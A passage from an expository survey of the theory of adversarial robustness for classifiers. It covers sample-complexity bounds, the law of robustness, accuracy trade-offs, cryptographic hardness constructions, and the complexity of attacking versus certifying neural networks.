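Picking a rule from the class can fail completely when there is an attacker, even if v = 1. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019). Their construction, roughly, starts with 300 inputs that are far apart and all have the correct label +1. Each rule in the class outputs +1 almost everywhere, but outputs −1 at 100 weak spots. The attacker can reach each of these weak spots from a different one of the 300 inputs. There is one rule for every selection of 100 inputs, and no two rules share a weak spot.

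Suppose only 200 of the 300 inputs ever occur, so that one rule has no weak spots near any of them. A learner who has seen 100 examples can choose a rule with no weak spots near those. But at least 200 inputs remain unseen, at least 100 of them occur, and the learner can't tell which. On average, the chosen rule has weak spots near at least 50 of the 200 inputs that occur, so an attacker can fool it at least a quarter of the time. Montasser and colleagues combined versions of this example of every size into one class, for which no number of training examples is enough.

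The learner can avoid this problem by giving an answer outside the class of rules. In this example, a majority vote of three different rules is right everywhere, because no two rules are wrong at the same point. The vote is not one of the rules, and theorists call a learner that may give such an answer "improper". Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning achieves robustness for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of permitted change.

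Their bound on the number of examples was of order v × v*/η, times logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension when points and rules swap roles. For linear boundaries it is of the same order as v, but for some classes it is as large as 2ᵛ⁺¹ − 1, which makes the bound exponential in v.

Two papers removed this factor in 2026. In August, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that a number of examples linear in v is enough when the class contains a perfectly robust rule. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same in September and also found the best possible rate when every rule in the class has some robust risk. If δ is the probability of an unlucky sample, the required numbers are of order

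- (v + log(1/δ))/η, to reach a robust risk of η when some rule in the class is perfectly robust;
- (v + log(1/δ))/η², to come within η of the best rule when none is.

Montasser's bound for the harder case still had extra logarithmic factors. Both new rates match those of ordinary learning, which is the special case where the attacker changes nothing, so nobody can improve them by more than a constant factor. For a class with v = 10, the new rates remove a factor that can be as large as 2,047.

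Hanneke and Shaeiri's method goes through every possible subset of the training examples, finds the rule with the fewest robust errors on each subset, and gives each of these rules one vote. If the vote fails near an example that none of the voters trained on, then many voters are wrong at the same nearby point, although any voter that had trained on the example would have been right there. We can therefore tell from a voter's mistakes which examples it did not train on. A class with a small v can produce only a few patterns of mistakes, and this limits how often the vote can fail. If the learner leaves out each of the n examples in turn, the vote trained on the others fails on at most 60v of the left-out examples.

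These rates are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result because the rates describe the worst distribution for each class. Linear boundaries in d dimensions have a v of order d, and on the worst distribution both ordinary and robust learning need about d examples. The two-centre task is unusually easy, since ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning about √d. An attacker can raise the number of examples needed on an easy distribution, but not far above the number needed on the worst distribution without an attacker.

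Robust learning still takes a lot of computation. Montasser also proved that for some classes a learner has to solve the robust fitting problem at least v* times, no matter how much data it has, while three rounds of fitting are enough for ordinary learning. Solving the robust problem even once requires finding the rule with the fewest robust errors, which may itself be intractable.

### The law of robustness

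Robustness depends on the size of the network as well as the amount of data. A network's Lipschitz constant L is one measure of how sensitive it is to small changes in its input. It is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If the sign of the output decides the label and the output for an input is +1, no change to that input of ℓ2 length less than 1/L can flip the label.

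Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have an L of at least order √(nd/p). They made three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits them more closely than the true pattern alone would allow, so it has memorised some of the noise.
- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is enormous.
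- The inputs follow a distribution with strong concentration of measure, or a mixture of such distributions. In such a distribution, a function with a small L has nearly the same value at almost every input.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1. Because of concentration, any fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so one of the two regions has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The function fits the data only if a good share of the n examples fall in that unlikely region, which happens with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

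Suppose a million examples lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. About a million parameters are enough to fit the labels, but the formula then gives an L of at least 10, which guarantees safety only against changes shorter than 0.1. To lower that bound on L to 1, the network needs 100 million parameters. In general, fitting the labels smoothly in d dimensions takes about d times as many parameters as fitting them alone.

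This example ignores constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) works them out, and the bound includes a factor of 1/512. With the constants included, the proven minimum in the example is below 0.02, too low to rule anything out. The law describes how robustness scales with network size but doesn't determine how large a particular network has to be.

Bubeck and Sellke used the law to estimate how many parameters a robust network needs, but called their estimates highly speculative. For handwritten digits, they estimated one to ten million parameters, assuming the digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. In earlier experiments, networks had become robust on digits at between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while existing networks trained for robustness on it had at most about a billion.

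The law doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise, and if the data has no noise, a small smooth network may fit it perfectly. The law also doesn't directly cover new inputs. For example, about nd parameters are enough to build a smooth function that has a small bump at each training example and is zero everywhere else. This function fits the training data robustly but is useless for classifying anything new.

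### Networks of exponential size

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) found that a network with about nd parameters can classify n training examples robustly if the two classes are far enough apart. But they also found that, for some tasks, a low robust risk on new inputs requires a network whose size is exponential in d, even though a flat boundary separates the classes and an ordinary learner can find it quickly.

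Their task resembles the one with the cube corners. The inputs lie on a grid with K points along each of d − 1 directions, and each grid point has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above or below ½, depending on the label. An attacker can erase this difference, so a robust network has to store the labels of most of the Kᵈ⁻¹ grid points. The VC dimension of a network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, so only an exponentially large network can produce every possible labelling. With K = 10 and the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the grid would have 10⁷⁸³ points.

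Real tasks are unlikely to have labels that jump arbitrarily between neighbouring grid points, and real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For data with k independent directions of variation (the intrinsic dimension), Li and colleagues proved that a network size roughly exponential in k is enough for robustness, and that some tasks need exponential size.

For handwritten digits, k may be only about 10. With d = 784 and classes 0.1 apart, the lower bound is about two parameters if we ignore constants. The upper bound is above 10³⁰ if the attacker's budget is half of what the separation allows. The true requirement could be anywhere in between, so the theorem doesn't show that robust networks for digits or photographs must be impractically large.

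### Does robustness reduce accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes a network somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d other, weak features equals ηy plus noise of size 1, where η = 3/√d.

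With d = 10,000, η is only 0.03, so a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. But the noise in the average of all the weak features is 0.01, a third of η, so the sign of the average is right more than 99.8% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 moves the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes its sign wrong more than 99.8% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

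No classifier can combine the two advantages. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on 10,000 inputs, and the first feature is misleading for 500 of them. The classifier makes at most 100 errors, so it labels at least 400 of those 500 correctly. Now the attacker shifts the weak features of the other 9,500. Each of them then looks exactly like an input of the opposite class with a misleading first feature, and the classifier gives at least 80% of them the opposite class's label. It is right on at most 1,900. If all 100 of its original errors were on misleading inputs, it is also wrong on all 500 of those once the attacker shifts them, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. Making the errors elsewhere lowers the total. In general, if the first feature is right with probability q and the ordinary error is δ, robust accuracy is at most δq/(1 − q).

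The attack works by making a typical member of one class look like a typical member of the other, so the conflict depends on how the distance between the classes compares with the attack budget. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance in four image datasets. The table gives ℓ∞ distances for pixel values between 0 and 1, excluding duplicates with conflicting labels and a handful of very noisy pictures.

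| Dataset | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class | Usual budget ε | First distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

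In all four datasets, the classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the furthest an attacker can move an input. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists under this condition. It gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. Moving an input by up to ε still leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so its label doesn't change.

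This is a good answer to the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict on these datasets, but it proves less about photographs in general. The classifier depends on every possible member of each class, and Yang and colleagues could only measure the pictures they had. In thousands of dimensions, finite sets of points tend to be far apart anyway. Pictures of random noise labelled by coin toss would also pass the test, although nobody could learn to label new ones. Tsipras and colleagues had also raised the possibility that, even where a perfect classifier exists, trained networks get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when robust training removes those features.

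When classes do shade into each other, there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, studied tasks in which the probability of a label changes gradually across the space of inputs. Suppose the second label is slightly more likely than the first in a small pocket of that space. A classifier that follows the pocket's edge is a little more accurate than one that ignores the pocket, but every input near that edge becomes open to attack. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best achievable balance and found that, for some budgets, learning as accurately as possible on ordinary inputs means doing worse than necessary under attack. They assumed that the inputs fill the whole cube with no thin regions, which is very different from the localised classes that researchers have measured in real images.

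For photographs, Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap and improved accuracy both with and without attacks. Li and colleagues suspect instead that networks of practical size can't represent the robust classifier. A network that robustly classified every picture in one dataset wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it might still fail on new pictures. By Li and colleagues' own theorem, around 184 million parameters, before logarithmic factors, would be enough to do this for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

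## Can a robust classifier be found in reasonable time?

In the counting argument from the discussion of data, the learner checks every candidate network, which would take exponential time. Theorists have ruled out any faster search for several artificial tasks, either by limiting how the learner can use the data or by assuming that a particular problem is computationally hard.

### Learning from averages

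Bubeck and colleagues, in the paper that contains the first list of explanations, limited the learner to the statistical query (SQ) model, in which it receives no individual examples. It can only choose a function that maps an input and its label to a number between 0 and 1, and request the function's average over the data. The answer may be off by up to τ. For example, the learner could request the share of inputs with label 1 and a first coordinate above 0.5. Anyone with real data can imitate T such answers using roughly T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries accurate to 0.01 correspond to about 10 million examples.

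Most standard training methods fit this model. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, adjusts the weights using averages over the data, as do logistic regression and support vector machines. Adversarial training also fits, because the attack on each example depends only on that example and the current network. Strictly, each step must average over many examples, since a step based on a single example isn't a statistical query. Nearest-neighbour methods, which compare a new input with individual training examples, fall outside the model.

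### Two classes hidden in noise

The hard task relies on distributions that look alike to anyone who measures only averages. The moments of a distribution are the averages of a number drawn from it, its square, its cube and so on. For a standard bell curve, the first three are 0, 1 and 0. A fair coin toss between −1 and +1 has the same first three moments. So does a number that is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. A learner who measures only these three averages can't tell any of the three distributions apart, even though the coin toss values are all at least 0.73 away from the values 0, √3 and −√3.

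Distributions with more values can match more moments. If they match m of them, the gap between the two sets of values shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Bubeck and colleagues blurred the values slightly to make the distributions smooth, and then hid them in a space with d dimensions:

1. Choose k perpendicular directions at random and keep them secret.
2. Along each hidden direction, let the inputs of one class follow one of the two distributions and the inputs of the other class follow the other.
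3. Along every remaining direction, give both classes ordinary bell-curve noise.

Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify an input by measuring it along them and checking which set of values the results are near. This classifier is robust because an attacker has to shift a large share of the k measurements to change the answer. By the counting argument, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to identify it if computing time is unlimited.

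A learner that can query only averages has to find the hidden directions by trial and error. A query reveals a difference from plain noise only if it happens to line up with those directions, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many sets of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any one query can detect only a tiny fraction of these sets, so the learner needs exponentially many queries. This holds even if the answers are so precise that matching their precision with real data would take exponentially many examples.

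The distributions have to match many moments. With the three-moment distributions above and d = 1,000, a learner could look for the hidden directions by measuring all of the roughly 42 billion fourth-order averages. If the distributions match 19 moments, the same method requires measuring about 5 × 10⁴¹ twentieth-order averages.

So far the task is hard even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues added one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A simple linear classifier that reads this coordinate is always right. But an attacker whose budget is slightly more than ρ can erase the difference, and then a classifier can use only the hidden directions. The robust classifier that uses them withstands changes of ℓ2 length up to about (log d)^0.49, while a typical input has length √d. For d = 1,000,000, this is about 3.6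 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants.

The bound needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only algorithms in the statistical query (SQ) model. Bubeck and colleagues expect nearest-neighbour methods to fail as well, because an input's distances to the two classes follow almost the same distribution. They also pointed out in 2018 that the only known fast algorithms for problems with exponential SQ bounds solve linear equations in finite arithmetic, whereas the inputs here are real numbers.

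### A task built from a pseudorandom generator

In their next paper, Bubeck and colleagues allowed the learner to use any fast algorithm, but relied on a cryptographic assumption. Their task uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. No fast algorithm can tell its outputs from truly random strings. Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits and the output has 2,000. The two classes are

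- class 0: a 0, followed by the generator's output for a random seed;
- class 1: a 1, followed by 2,000 random bits.

Robust learning fails for the following reasons:

1. Without an attacker, a classifier can read the first bit and is always right.
2. The attacker sets the first bit of every input to 0, which takes at most one flip.
3. The classifier now sees a 0 followed by a string, and has to tell whether the string came from the generator.
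4. Suppose some fast learner produces a classifier that is right 60% of the time. Then anyone could break the generator by training this classifier, putting a 0 in front of a suspicious string and looking at the answer. Training data would be no obstacle, because anyone can make more by running the generator on random seeds and tossing coins.
5. By assumption, nobody can break the generator quickly, so every fast learner ends up with a classifier that is barely better than chance.

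A robust classifier exists. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds, so at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings are outputs of the generator. Fewer than one random string in 10¹⁸ lies within 200 flips of any output. A classifier can therefore ignore the first bit and answer 0 whenever the rest is within 100 flips of an output. It is right on almost every input, even after an attacker flips 100 bits. But it has to search through all the seeds, which would take far too long.

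### The trapdoor

With an ordinary generator, robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run. Bubeck and colleagues wanted a task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn, so they needed a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its owner recognise the outputs quickly. They used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. Its designer multiplies two secret primes, each leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and publishes the product N. In the version that Degwekar and colleagues describe, the generator starts from a seed and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N. It outputs the last result in full, and for each earlier result it outputs a 1 if the result is odd and a 0 if it is even.

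With the primes 7 and 11, N is 77. If the seed is 2, the results are 4, 16, 25 and 9, so the output is 0, 0, 1 and then the number 9. Someone who knows the primes can run this backwards. Four numbers have the square 9 in this arithmetic (3, 25, 52 and 74), but only 25 is also a square, so it must be the previous result. In the same way, the two results before it must be 16 and then 4. In their original order, 4, 16 and 25 are even, even and odd, which matches the output. A long random string almost never passes this test, because each bit has only a 50% chance of matching. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, there is no known fast way to take the square roots without knowing them.

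This gives an efficient classifier, but it tolerates very few changes. The backward steps start from the final number, so they lead to unrelated results if the attacker flips even one of its bits. The defender then has to try every possible set of flips. A string of 2,000 bits has 2,000 possible single flips, but about 265 trillion possible sets of five. For any fixed number of flips, the search takes polynomial time. If the number of flips grows with the length of the string, the search becomes intractable. Whether a faster method exists is an open problem in number theory.

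Degwekar and colleagues discovered this gap. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged it in the 2019 version of their work and pointed to a fix, encoding the string with an error-correcting code. The code adds redundancy, so a decoder can recover the original string even after many bits are flipped. A simple code repeats each bit three times and decodes by majority vote. The defender first decodes the input and then uses the primes.

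### Larger attacks and slower classifiers

Degwekar and colleagues also used error-correcting codes to build new tasks, one of which has no fast robust classifier. It uses a function g that turns a string x into a single bit and is hard to compute on average. Inputs of class 0 consist of a 0 followed by an encoding of x and g(x). Inputs of class 1 consist of a 1 followed by an encoding of x and the opposite of g(x). If an attacker erases the first bit, a classifier can still decode the rest, but it must then check whether the last decoded bit equals g(x), which only a slow algorithm can do.

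Suitable functions g exist, because almost any function chosen at random will do. But generating examples of the task also requires computing g, so nobody could do that quickly either. To avoid this, Degwekar and colleagues gave a version based on a one-way permutation, a one-way function f that never gives two inputs the same output. To generate an example, one picks x and builds an input that contains f(x) and a bit that is easy to compute from x but hard to guess from f(x).

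Replacing g with a pseudorandom function makes the robust classifier fast to run but hard to learn. Anyone with the function's key can compute it quickly, but to anyone else its values look like coin tosses. The key's owner can decode an input and check its last bit, even after an attacker has flipped an eighth of the encoded bits. A learner without the key sees the function's values on the training examples, but these give no useful information about its value on a new x. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, so the hardness of this task depends only on the weakest cryptographic assumption in common use.

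However, the attack adds little to the difficulty here. The keyed function was already impossible to learn, and the task is easy without an attacker only because each input has its answer attached. The same is true of the tasks built from hidden directions and from the pseudorandom generator. A task made difficult by the perturbation itself would be more convincing, and Degwekar and colleagues built one from a problem called learning parity with noise.

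In this task, class 0 inputs are strings of bits that pass a secret list of parity checks. Each check picks out certain positions and requires an even number of 1s there. Class 1 inputs are strings of the same kind with every bit flipped. Without an attacker, a learner can recover an equivalent list of checks from the examples by solving linear equations, and can then generate new examples of both classes. But if an attacker flips a few bits at random, which requires no knowledge of the classifier, the equations become unreliable, and nobody knows a fast way to tell the classes apart.

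The efficient robust classifier relies on a list of checks that each cover a small, odd number of positions. For example, the list might contain 3,600 checks on strings of 28,800 bits, with each check covering 19 positions and no position appearing in more than 19 checks. Strings of class 0 pass every check. Flipping all the bits changes an odd number of bits in each check, so strings of class 1 fail every check. An attacker who flips 60 bits can change the results of at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 checks, which is fewer than half, so a majority vote still gives the right answer. The learner can find plenty of valid checks, but they cover many positions, so a few flips make their results useless.

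This classifier tolerates a number of flips proportional to the square root of the string's length. In principle, a slow classifier could withstand flips in a tenth of all the bits, but Degwekar and colleagues conjecture that no short secret would make classification fast against attacks of that size. If they are right, the number of bits the attacker may flip can alone determine whether a task of this kind has a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn or no fast robust classifier at all. They also built versions from learning with errors, a similar problem in which the inputs are lists of whole numbers and the attacker can change every number slightly.

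### How the definition and the attacker's reach matter

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied how the definition of "robust" affects what can be learned when the inputs are strings of n bits. The corrupted-instance definition compares the classifier's prediction on an altered input with the original input's label, while the error-region definition compares it with the altered input's true label. They prefer the error-region definition because even the true rule can have a corrupted-instance risk of 100%. This happens when the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, since flipping any of those bits changes the label.

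But the error-region definition requires the learner to know the correct labels for inputs that may never appear in the data. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data, and the label is either a copy of the first bit or a copy of the second. The learner can't tell from the examples which rule is right, and without an attacker it doesn't matter. If the attacker flips the first bit, the two rules disagree, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. So for at least one of the rules, the classifier's robust risk is 50% or more, however many examples the learner has seen.

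Gourdeau and colleagues extended this argument to almost every class of rules. If the inputs can follow any distribution, no reasonable number of examples is enough for robust learning, even against an attacker who flips only one bit. The only exception is a class of at most two rules that disagree on every input.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Montasser and colleagues that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, because the two define errors differently. Montasser and colleagues judge the prediction on an altered input against the original input's label, so each training example also gives the learner the required label for every altered version of it. Under the error-region definition, an altered version may have a different label that is not in the training examples.

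Even when inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the number of bits an attacker can flip can determine whether learning is possible. Suppose a rule outputs 1 exactly when all the bits in some chosen set are 1. If the set has 40 bits, a random input satisfies the rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a million examples will almost certainly all have the label 0. Without an attacker, a learner that always answers 0 is almost never wrong. But in more than half of all inputs, at least 20 of the 40 bits are 1. An attacker who can flip 20 bits can set the rest to 1, which changes the correct answer to 1. The learner can't prepare for this without knowing which 40 bits matter.

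This problem disappears if the attacker can flip only a few bits. When the set is small, examples with the label 1 are common enough for the learner to identify it. When it is large, the attacker can rarely switch on all the missing bits, so always answering 0 is safe. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn these rules robustly when the attacker can flip up to about log n bits, but not when the attacker can flip more.

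These obstacles concern data, and the learner can remove the last one by asking for labels of inputs it chooses. The learner starts from a string of all 1s, switches off one bit at a time, and asks whether the label changes. This reveals the rule exactly after n questions. For photographs, the equivalent would be asking people to label altered pictures.

Gourdeau and colleagues also gave a simple proof that robust learning can take too long to compute. They start with any ordinary learning problem that is hard for fast algorithms, repeat each of its n bits 2k + 1 times, and add the correct label as one extra bit. Without an attacker, a classifier can just read the label. An attacker who can flip k bits can flip the label bit but can't change the majority in any group of copies. A robust classifier therefore can't rely on the label bit, and a fast robust learner would solve the original problem.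 For n = 100 and k = 10, the input has 2,101 bits and the attacker may flip ten. The proof works under both definitions, and it also holds for learners who can ask for labels, provided the original problem is hard for them too.

### What each result assumes

| Task | What fast algorithms can't do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions (Bubeck and colleagues) | Learn a robust classifier | Nothing unproved, but the learner may use only averages |
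| Generator with a trapdoor (Bubeck and colleagues) | Learn a robust classifier | Quadratic residuosity |
| Encoded hard function (Degwekar and colleagues) | Run any robust classifier | Nothing unproved, or a one-way permutation if examples must be easy to generate |
| Encoded keyed function (Degwekar and colleagues) | Learn a robust classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Parity checks, few flips (Degwekar and colleagues) | Learn a robust classifier | Learning parity with noise is hard |
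| Parity checks, many flips (Degwekar and colleagues) | Run any robust classifier | Learning parity with noise stays hard even with a short secret about the checks |
| Lists of whole numbers, small changes (Degwekar and colleagues) | Learn a robust classifier | Learning with errors is hard |
| Repeated bits (Gourdeau and colleagues) | Learn a robust classifier | Some ordinary learning problem is hard |

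In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the weaknesses could affect quadratic residuosity. They could not affect the results that need no unproved assumption, and they would disprove the existence of one-way functions only if every candidate failed. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, some of which rely on relatives of learning with errors.

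Anthropic's separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind learning with errors, are more relevant to that assumption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum attack on some versions of the problem that have extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured version, which Degwekar and colleagues use.

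### Could photographs be this hard?

Nobody has proved a comparable result for natural data. Bubeck and colleagues called this the most important open question for their thesis that adversarial examples come from limits on computation. They noted that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

Conversely, Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a natural task were this hard, one-way functions would have to exist. For example, this would follow if some robust classifier for cats and dogs were right at least 90% of the time, but a single fast attack limited every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60%. The proof compares the attacked cat images with the attacked dog images. The two collections differ, since the robust classifier can tell them apart, but no efficiently learned classifier can do so reliably. A standard theorem in cryptography turns any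 such pair of collections into a one-way function, as long as a fast program can generate samples from both.

With two further conditions, the task would even provide a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret can read it. The sender would apply the attack to a new picture of a cat to send a 0, or of a dog to send a 1, and the receiver would read the message with the robust classifier. The first condition is that senders have a supply of new pictures, and the second is that the receiver has a way to create the task and its robust classifier together. The second condition isn't met for photographs.

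Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win, because either people can learn robust classifiers efficiently or they gain new cryptography. They would find it very surprising if cryptography came out of a natural task such as classifying images. Their optimistic interpretation is that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, so does a fast way to find it, which researchers just haven't discovered yet.

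This is an argument from plausibility. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so deriving them from an image classification task would not contradict anything they believe. The repeated-bits task also shows that some hard tasks may not yield cryptography. Its hardness requires only that every fast learner fails on some rule and some distribution, whereas the win-win theorem needs tasks that are hard when drawn at random.

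Part of the theorem does fit real networks. On the artificial tasks, every fast learner performs close to chance, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does far better than chance. But the theorem's 90% and 60% are flexible. In a two-class task, it would be enough if 99% robust accuracy were possible and fast learners could reach only 70%.

Degwekar and colleagues point out a more serious limitation. Their theorem requires a single attack that works against every efficiently learned classifier without examining it, whereas white-box attackers compute each change from the particular network they want to fool. If every network that people can train has its own weaknesses, but no single attack exploits them all, the theorem doesn't apply. Degwekar and colleagues can construct a single attack against all classifiers that run within a given time limit, but the attack takes longer as the limit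 rises, and this isn't enough to build a one-way function. Robust learning for photographs could therefore be intractable in this weaker sense without providing a way to build a new cipher.

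## Is it harder to certify a network than to attack it?

One altered picture that a network mislabels proves that it is vulnerable, but certifying that it is robust requires ruling out errors for every permitted change. With the usual budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, so there can be as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered pictures.

### Three kinds of question

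In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The question "Does this picture have an adversarial example within the budget?" is in NP, because the altered picture is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. Most theorists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

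The class Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some condition holds?", where the condition is quick to check for any given choice and reply. A chess player faces a similar question when looking for a move that wins a piece whatever the opponent does. Naming the move doesn't prove that it works, because someone still has to check every reply.

### How a network can encode a logic puzzle

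In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that for networks built from ReLUs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range. A ReLU is a unit that computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is itself NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network works as follows:

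1. It computes "not c" as 1 − c.
2. For each clause, it adds up the three values to get s and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s). This is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise, even if two or three of them are true.
3. It adds up the results. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied.

The inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the network also has to reject every value except 0 and 1. The check published by Katz and colleagues wrongly accepts 0.5. Using the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) instead fixes this, because it is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere between them.

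Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended the result to adversarial examples. For example, suppose every input variable starts at 0.5 and an attacker can change each one by up to 0.5. The network answers "solved" only if all clauses hold and all inputs are 0 or 1. It doesn't answer "solved" at the starting point, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast attack that never missed an adversarial example would therefore solve 3-SAT.

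Any exact method for determining whether an adversarial example exists can also prove that none does, so in this sense certifying a network is no harder than attacking it. However, every vulnerable input has a short proof of its vulnerability, while theorists expect that some robust inputs have no short proof of their robustness.

The obvious exact method is to check every combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs 0, and once these states are fixed the network is linear and easy to analyse. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues studied prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and so up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their method considers a ReLU's two states separately only when necessary, and for most ReLUs it never was. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "no conflict" when the other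 aircraft is far enough away.

### Choosing robust parameters

During training, the defender faces a different problem, which is to decide whether the network's parameters can be set so that no permitted change to the input changes the label. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even when the network must be robust on only one input. Their proof divides the variables of a logic formula between two players. The defender sets some of them as parameters, and the attacker then tries to satisfy the formula by setting the others as inputs. If a standard conjecture holds, the problem would remain intractable even for a defender who could solve any NP problem instantly.

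Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking published defences. The theorem only weakly supports that explanation. In an ordinary network, the defender can set every weight to zero, which makes the classifier perfectly robust but useless. The theorem avoids this trivial solution by allowing specially built networks and any quickly checkable rule about which parameters are valid, but it doesn't require the network to be accurate. Real training also aims for robustness on most inputs rather than a guaranteed solution to the hardest cases.

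### Attacking every input before answering

Marro and Lombardi also described a defence, Counter-Attack, that runs while the network is in use. For each incoming picture, the defender uses an exact attack to find the nearest picture that the network labels differently. If that picture is within ε of the incoming one, the defender refuses to answer.

This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker changes a picture x into x′, which is at most ε away and has a different label. Then x is also within ε of x′, so when the defender attacks x′, it finds a picture with a different label and refuses to classify x′.

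An attacker with a budget larger than ε can still succeed, but must find a wrongly labelled picture that keeps its wrong label under every further change of up to ε. The problem is to find a choice that works against every possible reply, and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The defender's task is only NP-hard, so the asymmetry now favours the defender. However, Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy in practice if the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

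The method prevents wrong answers by refusing to label some pictures, so an attacker can still force a refusal by moving a picture close to the boundary between two labels. The defender also refuses ordinary pictures that are near a boundary. With the best CIFAR-10 networks of 2024, which withstand attacks on only about 70% of pictures, the defender would refuse at least a fifth of ordinary pictures.

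### Why hardness doesn't stop attackers

Exact attacks are slow, so Marro and Lombardi tested how close fast ones come to the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. They used about 2,300 pictures each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and nine small networks for each dataset, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each picture they ran seven fast methods, one of which just added random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then computed the exact ℓ∞ distance with a solver.

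The fast methods overestimated the distance by about 4% to 5% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. These errors were predictable, so a defender could correct for much of the error. The whole experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours. With faster settings, the seven methods were nearly as accurate and took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

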